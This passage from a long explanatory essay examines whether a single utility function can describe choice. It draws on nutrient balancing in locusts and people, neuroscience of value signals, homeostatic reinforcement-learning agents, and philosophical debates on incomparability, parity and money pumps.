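| The deviation in protein alone | 10 | 30 |

The first three rows correspond to powers of 1, 2 and infinity in the drive function, and the last row corresponds to an overwhelming weight on protein. Biologists call the second row's rule "closest distance". They call the third row's rule "equal distance", because the animal is 5 units short of protein and 5 units over on carbohydrate. All four animals have the same target, but the last eats three times as much as the first.

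*Nutrient balancing in grasshoppers* (Raubenheimer and Simpson, 2003) compared two species of locust. *Locusta migratoria* eats only grasses, while the desert locust, *Schistocerca gregaria*, eats many kinds of plants. The researchers kept each insect alone during its last stage before adulthood, with ten insects per treatment. Some insects got two complementary foods, one with 28% protein and 14% carbohydrate and the other with the reverse. Others got only one food, ranging from 7% protein and 35% carbohydrate to 42% protein and no carbohydrate.

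When they could choose, both species balanced their diets, though the desert locusts took more protein. On a single food, the two species compromised differently. The grass-eaters' intakes resembled the closest-distance rule. An earlier experiment with 25 foods had also found this in the same species, according to *Can the nutritional geometric framework unveil how macronutrients in pollen shape solitary*, a review of research on bees. The desert locusts' intakes were closer to the equal-distance rule, and they ate larger excesses of protein. Both species developed more slowly on unbalanced foods.

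*Using nutritional geometry to define the fundamental macronutrient niche*, a study of pharaoh ants, gives the usual explanation for the difference. An animal that eats many kinds of food can expect to correct an imbalance at a later meal, so it can tolerate eating too much of one nutrient now. One that always eats the same kind of food can't. A comparison within one species, the desert locust, supports the explanation. Its solitary and swarming forms are genetically the same, but the swarming form travels further and eats more kinds of plants. *A comparison of nutritional regulation* (Simpson et al., 2002) found that the two forms need similar amounts of protein and carbohydrate, but that the swarming form eats a larger excess of the more abundant nutrient when its food is unbalanced. So an animal's nutrient targets and genes together do not determine how it trades one nutrient against another.

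The explanation doesn't fit every species. Morimoto tested it geometrically. The shortest line from the target to the line of possible meals meets that line at a right angle, so an animal following the closest-distance rule should produce an angle of 90 degrees on every food. *Locusta migratoria* stayed within 10 degrees of this. The desert locust's angles were 18 to 31 degrees too small on the four unbalanced foods, which means that it ate more than the rule predicts. *Spodoptera exempta*, a moth caterpillar with a specialised diet, was close to 90 degrees only on balanced and protein-rich foods. On carbohydrate-rich foods its angles were 36 to 42 degrees too small, a larger gap than its less specialised relative showed.

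Inferring an animal's drive function from its rule of compromise is also risky, because the body can convert some nutrients into others. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained simulated four-legged animals to look for two kinds of food. All received the same reward, based on how much they reduced the squared distance from their target. Animals whose bodies used up both nutrients at a steady rate followed the closest-distance rule, while those whose bodies could use a surplus of one nutrient to cover a shortage of the other followed the equal-distance rule. Changing the weights on the two nutrients also altered the compromise.

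This may be what happens in real locusts. Raubenheimer and Simpson found that desert locusts burned protein for energy when they were short of carbohydrate, and that the grass-eating species did not. The two species may therefore care about deviations in the same way but differ in their chemistry. Whether one nutrient can replace another is also a matter of degree, and the replacement may work in only one direction. Protein can partly replace carbohydrate as fuel, but carbohydrate can't replace protein because it contains no nitrogen.

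### Diluted protein in people

Gosby, Conigrave and colleagues (2011), in *Testing Protein Leverage in Lean Humans*, ran a similar experiment on 22 lean people. Each participant spent three four-day periods in a sleep centre and could eat as much as they liked from a menu of 28 foods. Every food came in three versions that tasted alike, with 10%, 15% or 25% of the energy from protein, and the participants didn't know which version they were getting. The table shows the average amounts they ate over four days, in megajoules (a megajoule is about 239 kilocalories).

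| Protein in the food | Total energy | Protein | Fat and carbohydrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.5 | 4.5 | 37.0 |
| 15% | 37.1 | 5.7 | 31.4 |
| 25% | 37.1 | 9.2 | 27.8 |

When the protein share of their diet fell from 15% to 10%, people ate 12% more, or about 260 extra kilocalories a day, mostly as snacks between meals. They would have had to eat about 43% more to keep their protein intake constant, so they made up only a little over a quarter of the shortfall. Their behaviour was a compromise between getting enough protein and not eating too much of everything else. Gosby and colleagues report that some animals compromise much less. Wild spider monkeys, for example, kept their protein intake constant over a wide range of diets.

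When the share of protein rose from 15% to 25%, however, the participants ate as much as before and took in 62% more protein. An equal-distance rule, with both nutrients measured in energy, predicts the same total energy intake on every diet. This fits the 15% and 25% diets but not the 10% diet. Keramati and Gutkin's function treats a surplus and an equal shortage as equally bad, so it may need a different shape on each side of the target to fit people's behavior.

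The Sydney trial provides limited evidence because it covered only four days and 22 people. According to *Protein appetite as an integrator in the obesity system*, a review of this research, three randomised trials have tested whether people give priority to protein. *Developmental contributions to macronutrient selection*, a trial with adult survivors of malnutrition, also found that people ate more when their food contained less protein. However, their energy intake rose progressively as the protein share fell from 25% to 10%, so the lack of change between 15% and 25% may be peculiar to the Sydney participants.

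Gosby and colleagues estimate that people who kept eating this way on the 10% diet, without using more energy, would gain about a kilogram a month. A utility function fitted to what the participants ate would assign a higher utility to the larger amount of food. But the participants didn't know what was in the food, and they might have chosen differently if they had.

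## Whether the brain uses a common currency

A utility function fitted to what people eat describes their choices but doesn't explain how they make them. Most economists are content with that. Milton Friedman compared decision-makers to an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he understood sophisticated geometry but doesn't need to, as Hayden and Niv recount in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021). Many neuroscientists go further and hold the common currency hypothesis, which says that the brain actually converts food, money, comfort and other people's approval into amounts of a single signal, then chooses the option with the most.

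### Looking for the signal

The neuroscientists Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argue that choosing between very different things requires something like a common currency. A person has to combine a food's taste, size and health benefits with how hungry she is, and then compare the result with options that have none of these features. They treat this only as a reason to look for a common signal in the brain, because other mechanisms might also produce orderly choices.

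Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, reviewed thirteen studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain activity. The rewards included money, food, drinks, relief from pain, a good reputation and pictures of attractive faces. For each study, they marked where activity was most strongly related to value. These spots lay close together in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and the adjacent part of the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes. Later reviews covered many more experiments. *The valuation system* (2013) pooled 206 imaging studies, and *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* adds pleasant smells and beautiful scenery to the rewards that activate these regions.

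The signals can be in the same place without being on the same scale. Levy and Glimcher therefore set a stricter test, which requires the activity to be equal when a person finds two different rewards equally desirable. By 2012, they knew of only two studies that met it. One compared money with time spent looking at attractive faces, and the other was their own study of money and food, *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2011).

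For that experiment, Levy and Glimcher recruited volunteers who had gone without food and water. The volunteers chose between a small amount of water for certain and a gamble on a larger amount, and made similar choices for food and money. These choices gave a utility scale for each reward. They also chose between different kinds of reward, which gave the exchange rates between the scales. If someone was indifferent between two dollars and ten crackers, for example, the two should produce the same activity in any area that uses a common scale. The volunteers then made more choices in a scanner. Activity in part of the hypothalamus mainly followed the value of food, and activity in the posterior cingulate cortex mainly followed the value of money. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum, a region deeper in the brain, followed both, but only the ventromedial prefrontal cortex did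 so on a common scale.

Researchers have also looked for a shared code in fine patterns of brain activity. They asked volunteers in a scanner to bid on snacks, sums of money and trinkets. They then trained a program to distinguish high bids from low ones on one kind of item, using activity in the upper part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The program could also distinguish high and low bids on the other two kinds. In the lower part, the patterns for snacks and trinkets were different, and a program trained on one did not work on the other. The brain may therefore value each kind of thing separately before it produces a more general signal.

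Every experiment that Levy and Glimcher reviewed included money, a gap they acknowledge. People spend much of their lives converting things into money, so a common scale for snacks and euros would be less surprising than one for snacks and friendship. A commentary on their review, on the blog *Common Currencies*, suggests testing people who claim to put one value strictly before another. If they really do, the brain's value signal should jump at the point where a choice begins to affect the higher value.

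### Whether the recordings show values

Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain normally computes values. They define a value as a single number for the worth of an item, on a scale that applies to every kind of good and doesn't depend on what else is on offer. On this definition, it should make sense to call one item twice as valuable as another. They accept that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex rises and falls with the values that experimenters infer from choices. But attention, the vigour of a movement and the likelihood of choosing the item also rise and fall with those values, and any of these could produce the same recordings.

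Some of the recordings also fit their definition badly. In the experiment that first reported value cells in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex, the cells responded more strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse than when it was better. This activity seems to reflect which option the monkey prefers more than how much each is worth. When monkeys see two offers one after the other, activity after the second tends to reflect the difference between them. The cells may be adjusting to the range of rewards on offer, since their firing rate is limited. Hayden and Niv think the simpler explanation is that the comparison has already happened, in which case the activity can't be what the brain compares.

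Brain activity that distinguishes several amounts of juice may not encode their value. Hayden and Niv discuss an experiment in which researchers could tell from the activity of monkeys' orbitofrontal cells whether a picture predicted 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 millilitres of juice. The cells might have encoded four different outcomes without placing them on a common scale. A better test would offer two pictures worth 0.05 millilitres each, in a combination the monkey had never seen, and check whether the activity matched that for a single picture worth 0.10. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had done this.

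Passing the test would be impressive, but failing it would not be strong evidence against a utility function, which need not make two small drinks worth exactly one large one. Hayden and Niv dispute the stronger claim that the brain has a cardinal scale.

### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv also describe ways to choose that don't require a value for each option. Someone looking for an apartment could compare the rents, stop if one is clearly lower, and otherwise compare the sizes. She could also pick whichever apartment is best on the most features. In laboratory studies where people uncover information piece by piece, they tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next, which is not what we would expect if they were working out the value of each option. Such shortcuts can explain the Allais preferences, which no expected utility function fits. The shortcuts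 can also produce cyclic preferences, so if people rely on them, even the weak claim that a utility function represents their choices may be false.

An animal can also learn what to do without learning what its options are worth. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from rewards, has a method called "actor-critic" that works this way. One part, the critic, predicts how much reward to expect in a situation. The other part, the actor, becomes more likely to repeat an action that brought more than the critic predicted, and less likely to repeat one that brought less. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so that it always chooses the third action, which is one of the two best. But nobody could tell from these weights that the fourth action is just as good as the third, or that the second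 is better than the first.

People sometimes behave as if they had learned in this way. In one experiment that Hayden and Niv describe, participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they were then offered the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the one that sometimes punished them. This makes sense if they had learned to avoid the first and pick the second. They could instead have learned each option's value relative to its usual alternative, but such values would not be on a common scale.

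The actor-critic method removes the common scale from the moment of choice but still seems to need one during learning. Drops of juice can be compared directly because they are all juice. But if one action brings food and another brings water, the critic has to express both as amounts of reward before it can calculate whether an outcome was better than expected. Hayden and Niv concede that reinforcement learning presupposes a common reward scale in this sense, though they deny that the rewards must have all the properties economists expect of utility.

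### The case for a causal role

The evidence for the common currency hypothesis goes beyond correlations, and much of it comes from monkeys choosing between juices. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* summarises this work. Some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex respond to the value of one of the juices on offer, some to which juice the monkey chooses, and others to the value of the chosen juice. These are the inputs and outputs one would expect in a circuit that compares values. If the region merely recorded the monkey's decision, the cells that respond to the value of a single offer would be harder to explain.

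Electrical stimulation provides more direct evidence. Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex in monkeys has shown that the offer values encoded there affect choices, according to *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) argue that the region also helps to compare these values. *Economic and social values in the brain* reports that in people, damage to the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex is associated with indecisiveness and poor economic decisions.

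Other interventions have given less consistent results. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports the finding stated in its title, and *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that damaging or inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex has had conflicting effects across studies. Several other regions also have signals related to value, and interfering with them changes choices too, so one region may be able to compensate for another. The stimulation results are good evidence that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex can affect decisions, but weaker evidence about what that activity represents, since stimulating cells that encode preference or attention could also bias a choice.

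The question remains open. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a 2025 article on theories of the orbitofrontal cortex, presents the value theory as comprehensive and supported by decades of evidence. For example, some cells respond less to the smell of a juice after the animal has drunk its fill. A value signal should weaken in this way, but the animal also pays less attention to the juice once it has had enough, so the weaker response could reflect attention instead.

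### Mice that are both hungry and thirsty

Aristotle wondered whether a man who was equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck between food and drink. Later philosophers replaced the man with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) studied the problem in mice in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*. They deprived the mice of food and water, held their heads still, and gave them one spout for water and another for salty liquid food. Two thirds of the trials began with a smell that meant both were available. The mouse got a little of whichever it licked first, and it could make hundreds of choices before it was full.

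Richman and colleagues considered three ways a hungry, thirsty mouse might choose between food and water. A mouse that put one need first would drink until it was no longer thirsty and then eat, or the reverse. A mouse that always served its greater need would reduce that need until the two were equal, and then alternate regularly. An animal that followed Keramati and Gutkin's drive function and considered only its next mouthful should behave roughly this way, because reducing the larger deficit brings the larger reward. A mouse with no strategy would choose at random.

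In 22 sessions, the 15 mice instead made long runs of one choice and then suddenly switched. When hunger and thirst were about equal, the mice repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time. The run lengths fitted a constant switching chance of about 6% per choice, which implies an average run of about 16 choices. Thirstier mice were more likely to choose water, but the previous choice predicted the next one better than the balance of hunger and thirst did.

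Needs were the worse predictor even though that comparison probably favoured them. Richman and colleagues measured a mouse's thirst at any moment by how much water it went on to collect before it stopped, so a mouse in the middle of a long run of drinking counted as thirstier partly because it was about to drink more.

The researchers also recorded from hundreds of brain cells at once in seven mice, using four probes that ran through the cortex, the hypothalamus and several other regions. They looked at activity in the second before each smell, when the mouse didn't know whether food and water were about to become available. About 20% of the cells already contained information about its next choice. These cells were spread across the brain, and those in the hypothalamus and midbrain were more informative than those in the cortex. The activity predicted the mouse's choice poorly just before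 it switched between food and water, so it wasn't merely a trace of the last reward. The researchers interpret these results to mean that the mouse's choice is already set before the options are offered.

Richman and colleagues explain this with a model in which the brain's state moves like a ball on a landscape with two hollows, one for food and one for water. Hunger deepens the food hollow and thirst deepens the water hollow. When the smell arrives, the mouse chooses food or water according to where the ball is. Random disturbances push the ball around. A deep hollow usually holds it, but a large enough disturbance can push it into the other, even when the mouse's needs haven't changed.

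The model makes some predictions that a simple habit of repetition would not. If the ball keeps moving between choices, a mouse that waits longer should be more likely to switch, and this was the case. The researchers also used light to activate thirst cells for ten seconds at a time in mice that were hungry but not thirsty. Sometimes the mice switched to water and kept drinking for at least ten seconds after the light went off, and sometimes they carried on eating. The model predicts both outcomes, since deepening the water hollow makes a switch likelier but doesn't force one. (Only two hungry mice took part in this test.)

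Kaj Sotala's imaginary mind switched desires by following fixed rules, without calculating which was worth more. A real mouse, however, can apparently switch when nothing relevant has changed, so a utility function that depends only on its levels of food and water would fail to predict its choices. Adding a penalty for switching would help to explain the long runs, and may also explain why they are useful. Food and water are seldom side by side in the wild, and an animal that alternated after every mouthful would waste much of its time. But the function would also have to include chance, because a mouse in the same state sometimes stays and sometimes switches.

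The experiment isn't evidence against every kind of common scale. In the model, hunger and thirst shape the same landscape, so the depths of the two hollows have to be comparable. But the mice don't seem to compare the value of food with the value of water every time they choose.

### One learner or several

Someone building an artificial animal has to decide where to combine its different needs. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares two designs in a simple simulation. An agent moves around a grid with a different resource concentrated in each corner. It has four internal levels, one for each resource. Each level starts at 0.5, has a target of 5 and falls slightly with every step. The agent can see only the squares next to it, and if it stays in one corner, its other three levels keep falling.

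In the first design, a single neural network learns to maximise one reward, which covers all four needs and is based on Keramati and Gutkin's drive function. In the second, four smaller networks each learn from a reward for one need. Each network scores the four possible moves, and the agent adds up the scores for each move and makes the one with the highest total. The two designs have about the same number of adjustable parameters.

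The separate learners needed much less deliberate exploration. Programs like these usually start by moving at random so that they don't settle too early on the first strategy that works. The single learner did better with thousands of steps of gradually decreasing randomness, while the separate learners did as well or better with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the conflict between needs itself produces exploration. When the water learner prevails and the agent heads for water, the food learner learns about places it would never have steered the agent toward.

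The separate learners also coped better with damage. Halfway through the 30,000 steps, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, far above its target. The single learner lost control of the other three levels and didn't clearly recover, but the separate learners kept those three near the target.

Some of this difference may come from the particular formula for the combined reward. The single learner's drive was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the deviations. Suppose one level is 1 unit below its target and the others are perfect. Correcting it lowers the drive from 1 to 0, for a reward of 1. If another level is stuck 15 units too high and still counts in the formula, then

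before: √(15⁴ + 1⁴) ≈ 225.002

after: √(15⁴) = 225

and the same correction earns only about 0.002. The stuck need swamps the others. With a plain sum of squared deviations, the correction would earn 1 in both cases, because the stuck level adds the same 225 before and after. A single reward therefore doesn't have to be this fragile, although the network would still face an internal level it had never seen in training.

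*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), by the same researchers, reports simulations in a wider variety of environments. Separate learners again explored without being told to. They also adapted better when the environment changed, and they kept their levels under control as the number of needs grew. The paper attributes their performance partly to the exploration and partly to more efficient representation. A network with one need can concentrate on the features of the world relevant to it, while a single network for all needs has to learn how every combination of needs and surroundings affects one total.

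Both designs appear in later work. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) uses a single learner for a problem with two resources, which has fewer combinations to learn. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the separate learners as an extension of Keramati and Gutkin's framework in which the needs compete when the agent chooses an action.

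The separate learners also need a common scale, because adding their scores makes sense only if a point from the water learner counts for as much as a point from the food learner. If we doubled all the water learner's scores, the agent would go for water more often, just as a higher *w* makes the honest answer win more often. The simulations suggest that an agent can do better by combining its needs when it chooses an action than by combining them earlier, in the reward, but not that it can avoid combining them.

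### What a common signal would show

An animal has only one body, so its brain has to combine its different needs somewhere before it moves. If the brain does this with a signal that measures the value of every option, finding that signal would show how the animal chooses, but not that food and water are good for the same reason or that one can replace the other. Equal signals for a meal and a drink would mean only that the animal is equally inclined to take either. The absence of such a signal would not refute monism or rule out a utility function, since neither depends on how the brain chooses.

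A brain signal that tracks preferences would also track bad ones. *Different brain regions support deliberation during food choice*, a 2025 imaging study, compared people with anorexia nervosa to healthy people as they chose between foods. The two groups valued particular foods very differently. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was only weakly related to how much participants valued the foods (estimate 2.39, 94% interval −0.05 to 4.83), but this relationship did not detectably differ between the groups. If the signal is real, it reflects how much a patient wants a food, even when her illness makes her want it too little.

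## Options that seem impossible to rank

If Buridan's ass found food and water equally attractive, a little extra water would end its hesitation. Some human choices don't get easier in this way. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could succeed as a lawyer or a clarinettist, and for whom neither career seems better. A small rise in the lawyer's salary doesn't seem to make law the better choice, although it would if the two careers had been exactly equal. Raz concluded that neither career is better and that they aren't equally good. If he is right, the careers are unranked, and no single utility function can represent how they compare.

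### The lawyer's raise

Chang calls this the small improvement argument. Let A be the legal career, A+ the same career with $1,000 more a year, and B the musical career. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the argument out roughly like this:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

All the comparisons must be in the same respect, such as how good the career would be for her. The conclusion follows because if A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A, so it would be better than B, which would contradict the third premise.

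It is easy to accept that the raise improves the legal career. The argument depends mostly on the claim that the improved career still isn't better than music. Her feeling that the two careers are close isn't enough to support that claim, because if they were exactly equal, even one extra dollar would make the legal career better. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) notes that someone choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar.

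Assigning utilities to these options leads to a contradiction. Suppose A gets 10 and A+ gets 10.1. B must also get 10, since it is neither better nor worse than A. But B is also neither better nor worse than A+ (music can't be better than the better-paid legal career if it isn't better than the worse-paid one), so it must get 10.1. Treating differences of less than 1 as no preference would explain why she can't choose between law and music, but it would also imply that she doesn't prefer the higher salary.

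The argument assumes transitivity. Someone who insists that the careers are exactly equal, and that the raise still doesn't make law better than music, has a complete ranking but not a transitive one. This may be why *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) concludes that this argument and two variants of it arguably threaten the possibility of rational choice only if the ranking is complete. A gap in the ranking leaves two options that nothing beats, whereas a complete ranking with the same pattern would be inconsistent.

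### Incomparable, or on a par

Raz accepts the argument and concludes that there is no truth about which career is better or whether they are equal. He thinks some incomparability of this kind is part of having certain relationships. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz's explanation is that only people who refuse to compare companionship with money are capable of that kind of companionship. He rejects the explanation that they think companionship is worth more, because then anyone who gave it up for money would be acting against reason, which he denies. Chang objects that Raz's view makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

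Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts the small improvement argument but thinks Raz draws too strong a conclusion from it. The argument rules out "better", "worse" and "equally good", but the careers are incomparable only if no other relation could hold between them. Chang proposes a fourth relation, which she calls parity.

Chang argues for a fourth relation by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. She then imagines a dreadful sculptor, who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. A series of small improvements, each in one respect only, leads from this sculptor to Michelangelo. Chang holds that a small change of this kind can't make two comparable artists incomparable. If so, every sculptor in the series is comparable with Mozart, including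 Michelangelo. Since Michelangelo is neither more creative than Mozart, less creative, nor equally creative, a fourth relation must hold between them.

This "chaining argument" resembles an ancient paradox. A man with no hair is bald, and one more hair never stops a bald man from being bald, so everyone is bald. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that Chang's argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with" in the same way. Chang had anticipated this and replied that the phrase isn't vague. But if the phrase is precise and some sculptor is incomparable with Mozart, then one small improvement somewhere in the series leading up to that sculptor must cross a sharp boundary. The principle about small changes therefore comes close to assuming that no such sculptor exists, which is what the argument was meant to show.

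Derek Parfit had an idea similar to parity. He imagined two poets and a novelist competing for a prize. The first poet is not worse than the novelist, and the second poet is slightly better than the first but still not better than the novelist. Parfit thought such comparisons could be imprecise, and would remain so even if we knew all the facts.

A single utility function can't represent parity, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. It assigns each option a number, and one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another. A set of utility functions can leave Mozart and Michelangelo unranked, but that doesn't show whether they are on a par or incomparable.

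Rabinowicz offers a way to accept parity and keep utility functions for individual people. On his account, X is better than Y if everyone is rationally required to prefer X, and the two are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. One person could then prefer law and another music without either being mistaken, and both could have complete rankings. A utility function could represent each person's ranking, but no single function could represent which options are better. Counting every combination of permitted and required preferences, Rabinowicz finds fifteen possible relations between two options, compared with Chang's four.

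### Vague, or merely unknown

Broome thinks the apparent gap is vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether the legal career is better than the musical one. On this view, the claim that law is better is neither true nor false, whereas it would be false if the careers were incomparable or on a par.

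To see Broome's argument, keep the musical career fixed and vary the lawyer's salary. Music is better if the law pays $20,000, and law is better if it pays $500,000. Suppose that from $100,000 to $200,000 neither is better and they aren't equal. The top of this range can't be perfectly sharp, so at $205,000, say, it is presumably indeterminate whether law is better. It is false that music is better at that salary, because music wasn't better even when the law paid less. Broome now applies what he calls the collapsing principle:

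*If it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y.*

According to this principle, law is better at $205,000, so the ranking there wasn't indeterminate after all. The same reasoning applies to every salary near the top of the range. If there is a gap, it must therefore have sharp edges, where a single extra dollar can make the legal career better when it wasn't before. Broome finds it easier to give up the gap. If the ranking is indeterminate throughout the range, neither "law is better" nor "music is better" is false there, so the principle doesn't apply.

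Several philosophers have given counterexamples to the collapsing principle. For example, suppose Smith and Jones are equal in every skill that clearly counts as cleverness, but Smith is better at chess, and it is vague whether chess counts. It is false that Jones is cleverer but not false that Smith is, so the principle implies that Smith is cleverer. That seems wrong, because skill at chess may have nothing to do with cleverness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that such cases weaken Broome's argument.

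A simpler argument for vagueness is that everyone already accepts that words like "good" are vague, so if vagueness explains our hesitation, we don't need gaps or a fourth relation as well. Chang replies that hard choices differ from borderline cases of baldness. If a man is borderline bald, we can stipulate that he counts as bald, and that settles everything of substance. But someone who stipulates that law is better than music still seems to face the question of how the two careers compare. This difference is real, though it may exist only because choosing a career matters more than deciding whether to call someone bald.

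If Broome is right, each way of making "better" precise gives a complete ranking with its own utility function. For the friend with the bad novel, these could be the functions that give honesty a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. The same set of functions could represent a ranking with gaps, but on Broome's view either the truth is better, or the lie is, or they are equal, though it is indeterminate which.

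In *The case for comparability* (2022), Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl defend complete comparability by appealing to how comparative words work in general. People who hear that John is "glofer" than Mary, and Mary "glofer" than Fred, know that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what the word means. Dorr and colleagues think it is just as general a rule that, of any two things that can be assessed for a quality, either one has more of it or they have it equally. They allow for words with two meanings. Asking whether a seminar is longer than Fifth Avenue is odd because "long" can refer to time or to distance.

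One set of their arguments assumes that anything good is better than anything that isn't, a principle they call Strong Monotonicity. To apply it to the careers, suppose we set the standard for a "good" career between the two salaries, so that A+ is good and A is not. The musical career B is then better than A if it is good, and worse than A+ if it isn't. Either way, one of the judgments behind the small improvement argument is false. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) rejects these arguments. Someone who believes in gaps can also accept a weaker principle, that anything at least as good as a good thing is good. This still connects "good" with "better" but doesn't rank A or A+ against B.

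The main evidence against complete comparability is that many qualities have several dimensions. If Jones is more quick-witted and Smith is much better at mathematics, whether Smith is cleverer depends on how much each skill counts, and nothing seems to determine that, as with the weight *w*. However, nothing seems to determine exactly how many hairs a man needs to stop being bald either, and Dorr and colleagues think that he is still either bald or not bald. Their principle is therefore compatible with vagueness, and also with the careers having a definite ranking that we don't know. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl accept several controversial consequences of the principle, which critics may instead treat as reasons to reject it.

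If the principle is true, a single function can represent how good each career in any finite set would be for someone, but that doesn't mean a utility function represents her preferences. If she knows that she doesn't know which of two careers is better, she may neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them, which leaves a gap in her own ranking.

### Two trades and a pay cut

Someone with unranked options may seem to be easy prey. Suppose she has the better-paid legal career, A+, and a dealer in careers makes her two offers:

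1. He offers her the musical career, B, in exchange for A+. Neither is better, so she may accept.
2. He then offers her the ordinary legal career, A, in exchange for B. Neither is better, so she may accept again.

She is now a lawyer earning $1,000 a year less than before, which she could have avoided by refusing both trades. The dealer could continue by offering a slightly worse musical career, then a slightly worse legal one, and so on, making her as badly off as he liked.

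The stamp collector with cyclic preferences wanted every swap she paid for. This person has no preference for either trade, so she might stop at any point. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, admits that this is a poor way to exploit anyone, since she might keep the musical career and leave the dealer with nothing but a swap. He still thinks it tells us something about how she should choose. His argument goes like this:

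1. It is irrational to make both trades, because she knowingly ends up with less than she could have kept for free.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, at least one of the choices in it must be irrational.
3. Choosing A over B isn't irrational. By then A+ is gone, and neither of the remaining careers is better.
4. Giving up A+ for B must therefore be irrational. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she will in fact do later, so this holds even if she would go on to refuse A.

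Gustafsson concludes that she should take precautions. She shouldn't pass up an option if doing so could leave her with a worse version of it and couldn't lead to anything better. This protects her from the two trades, but he then designs a pump that uses her caution against her. Suppose she is a lawyer on $100,000 and knows that the dealer will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

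1. Take a pay cut of $1,000.
2. Take a pay cut of $2,000.
3. Become a musician.
4. Become a musician on $1,000 a year less than in the previous offer.

We can work out what she should do by starting with the last offer. If she reaches the worse-paid musical career, she may accept or refuse it, because it is unranked against law. Refusing the better-paid musical career could therefore leave her with the worse-paid one and couldn't lead to anything better, so if she is cautious, she will accept it. This means that she will become a musician if she refuses the $2,000 pay cut. She may accept or refuse that pay cut, because music is unranked against law at $98,000. Refusing the $1,000 pay cut could therefore leave her in law at $98,000 and couldn't lead to anything better than law at $99,000, so if she is cautious, she will accept it and lose $1,000 a year for nothing.

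The reasoning is valid but leads to strange advice. She could refuse all four offers and keep her salary without going against her preferences. Instead, she pays $1,000 a year to protect herself from later choices that she could make safely. Gustafsson answers that she can't count on making them safely, because her preferences don't rule out the bad ones. He grants that this may seem puzzling if she is certain what she would choose. But if she can hold herself to a rule, his third step is false, because accepting the worse option later would break the rule.

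A person can't hold in mind a ranking of every pair of options, but Gustafsson thinks completeness requires only that she would arrive at a ranking of any two if she compared them. Similarly, a pocket calculator can add any two numbers it can display without storing all the sums. The person choosing between law and music, however, has compared them and didn't arrive at a ranking.

### Remembering what one turned down

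Thornley proposes that she protect herself by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. If she gives up A+ for music, she can't later accept A, because A is worse than A+. The rule also works against the four offers. Once she has refused the better-paid musical career, she will never accept the worse-paid one, so refusing is safe. Similarly, if she refuses a pay cut of $1,000, she will never accept one of $2,000. She therefore no longer has any reason to pay the dealer to go away.

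The rule would be less attractive if it sometimes forced her to choose what she liked less. Thornley proves that this can't happen if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. In the simplest case, she can have X now or wait and choose between Y and Z. To force a worse choice, the rule would have to forbid Y because Y is worse than X, and leave her with Z, which is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would then be worse than X too. She would have foreseen that both later options were worse than X and taken X at the start, so she would never have faced the choice between Y and Z.

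Gustafsson objects that the rule makes her choices depend on the past. Imagine two clarinettists with the same preferences. One turned down a legal job at $101,000, and the other never had an offer from a law firm. A firm now offers each of them a job at $100,000. The rule allows only the second to accept, although both have the same options. Gustafsson thinks only the options still available should guide a choice, and regards the rejected job as a sunk cost.

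People are usually right to ignore sunk costs. Someone who sits through a dull film because she paid for the ticket does something she likes less because of money she can't get back. But the first clarinettist doesn't like music less than the legal career she refuses. The rule only selects between options that her preferences leave open, so following it doesn't make her worse off by her own standards. Other ways of choosing, such as tossing a coin, have just as little to do with the merits of the careers, and they don't protect her from the pump.

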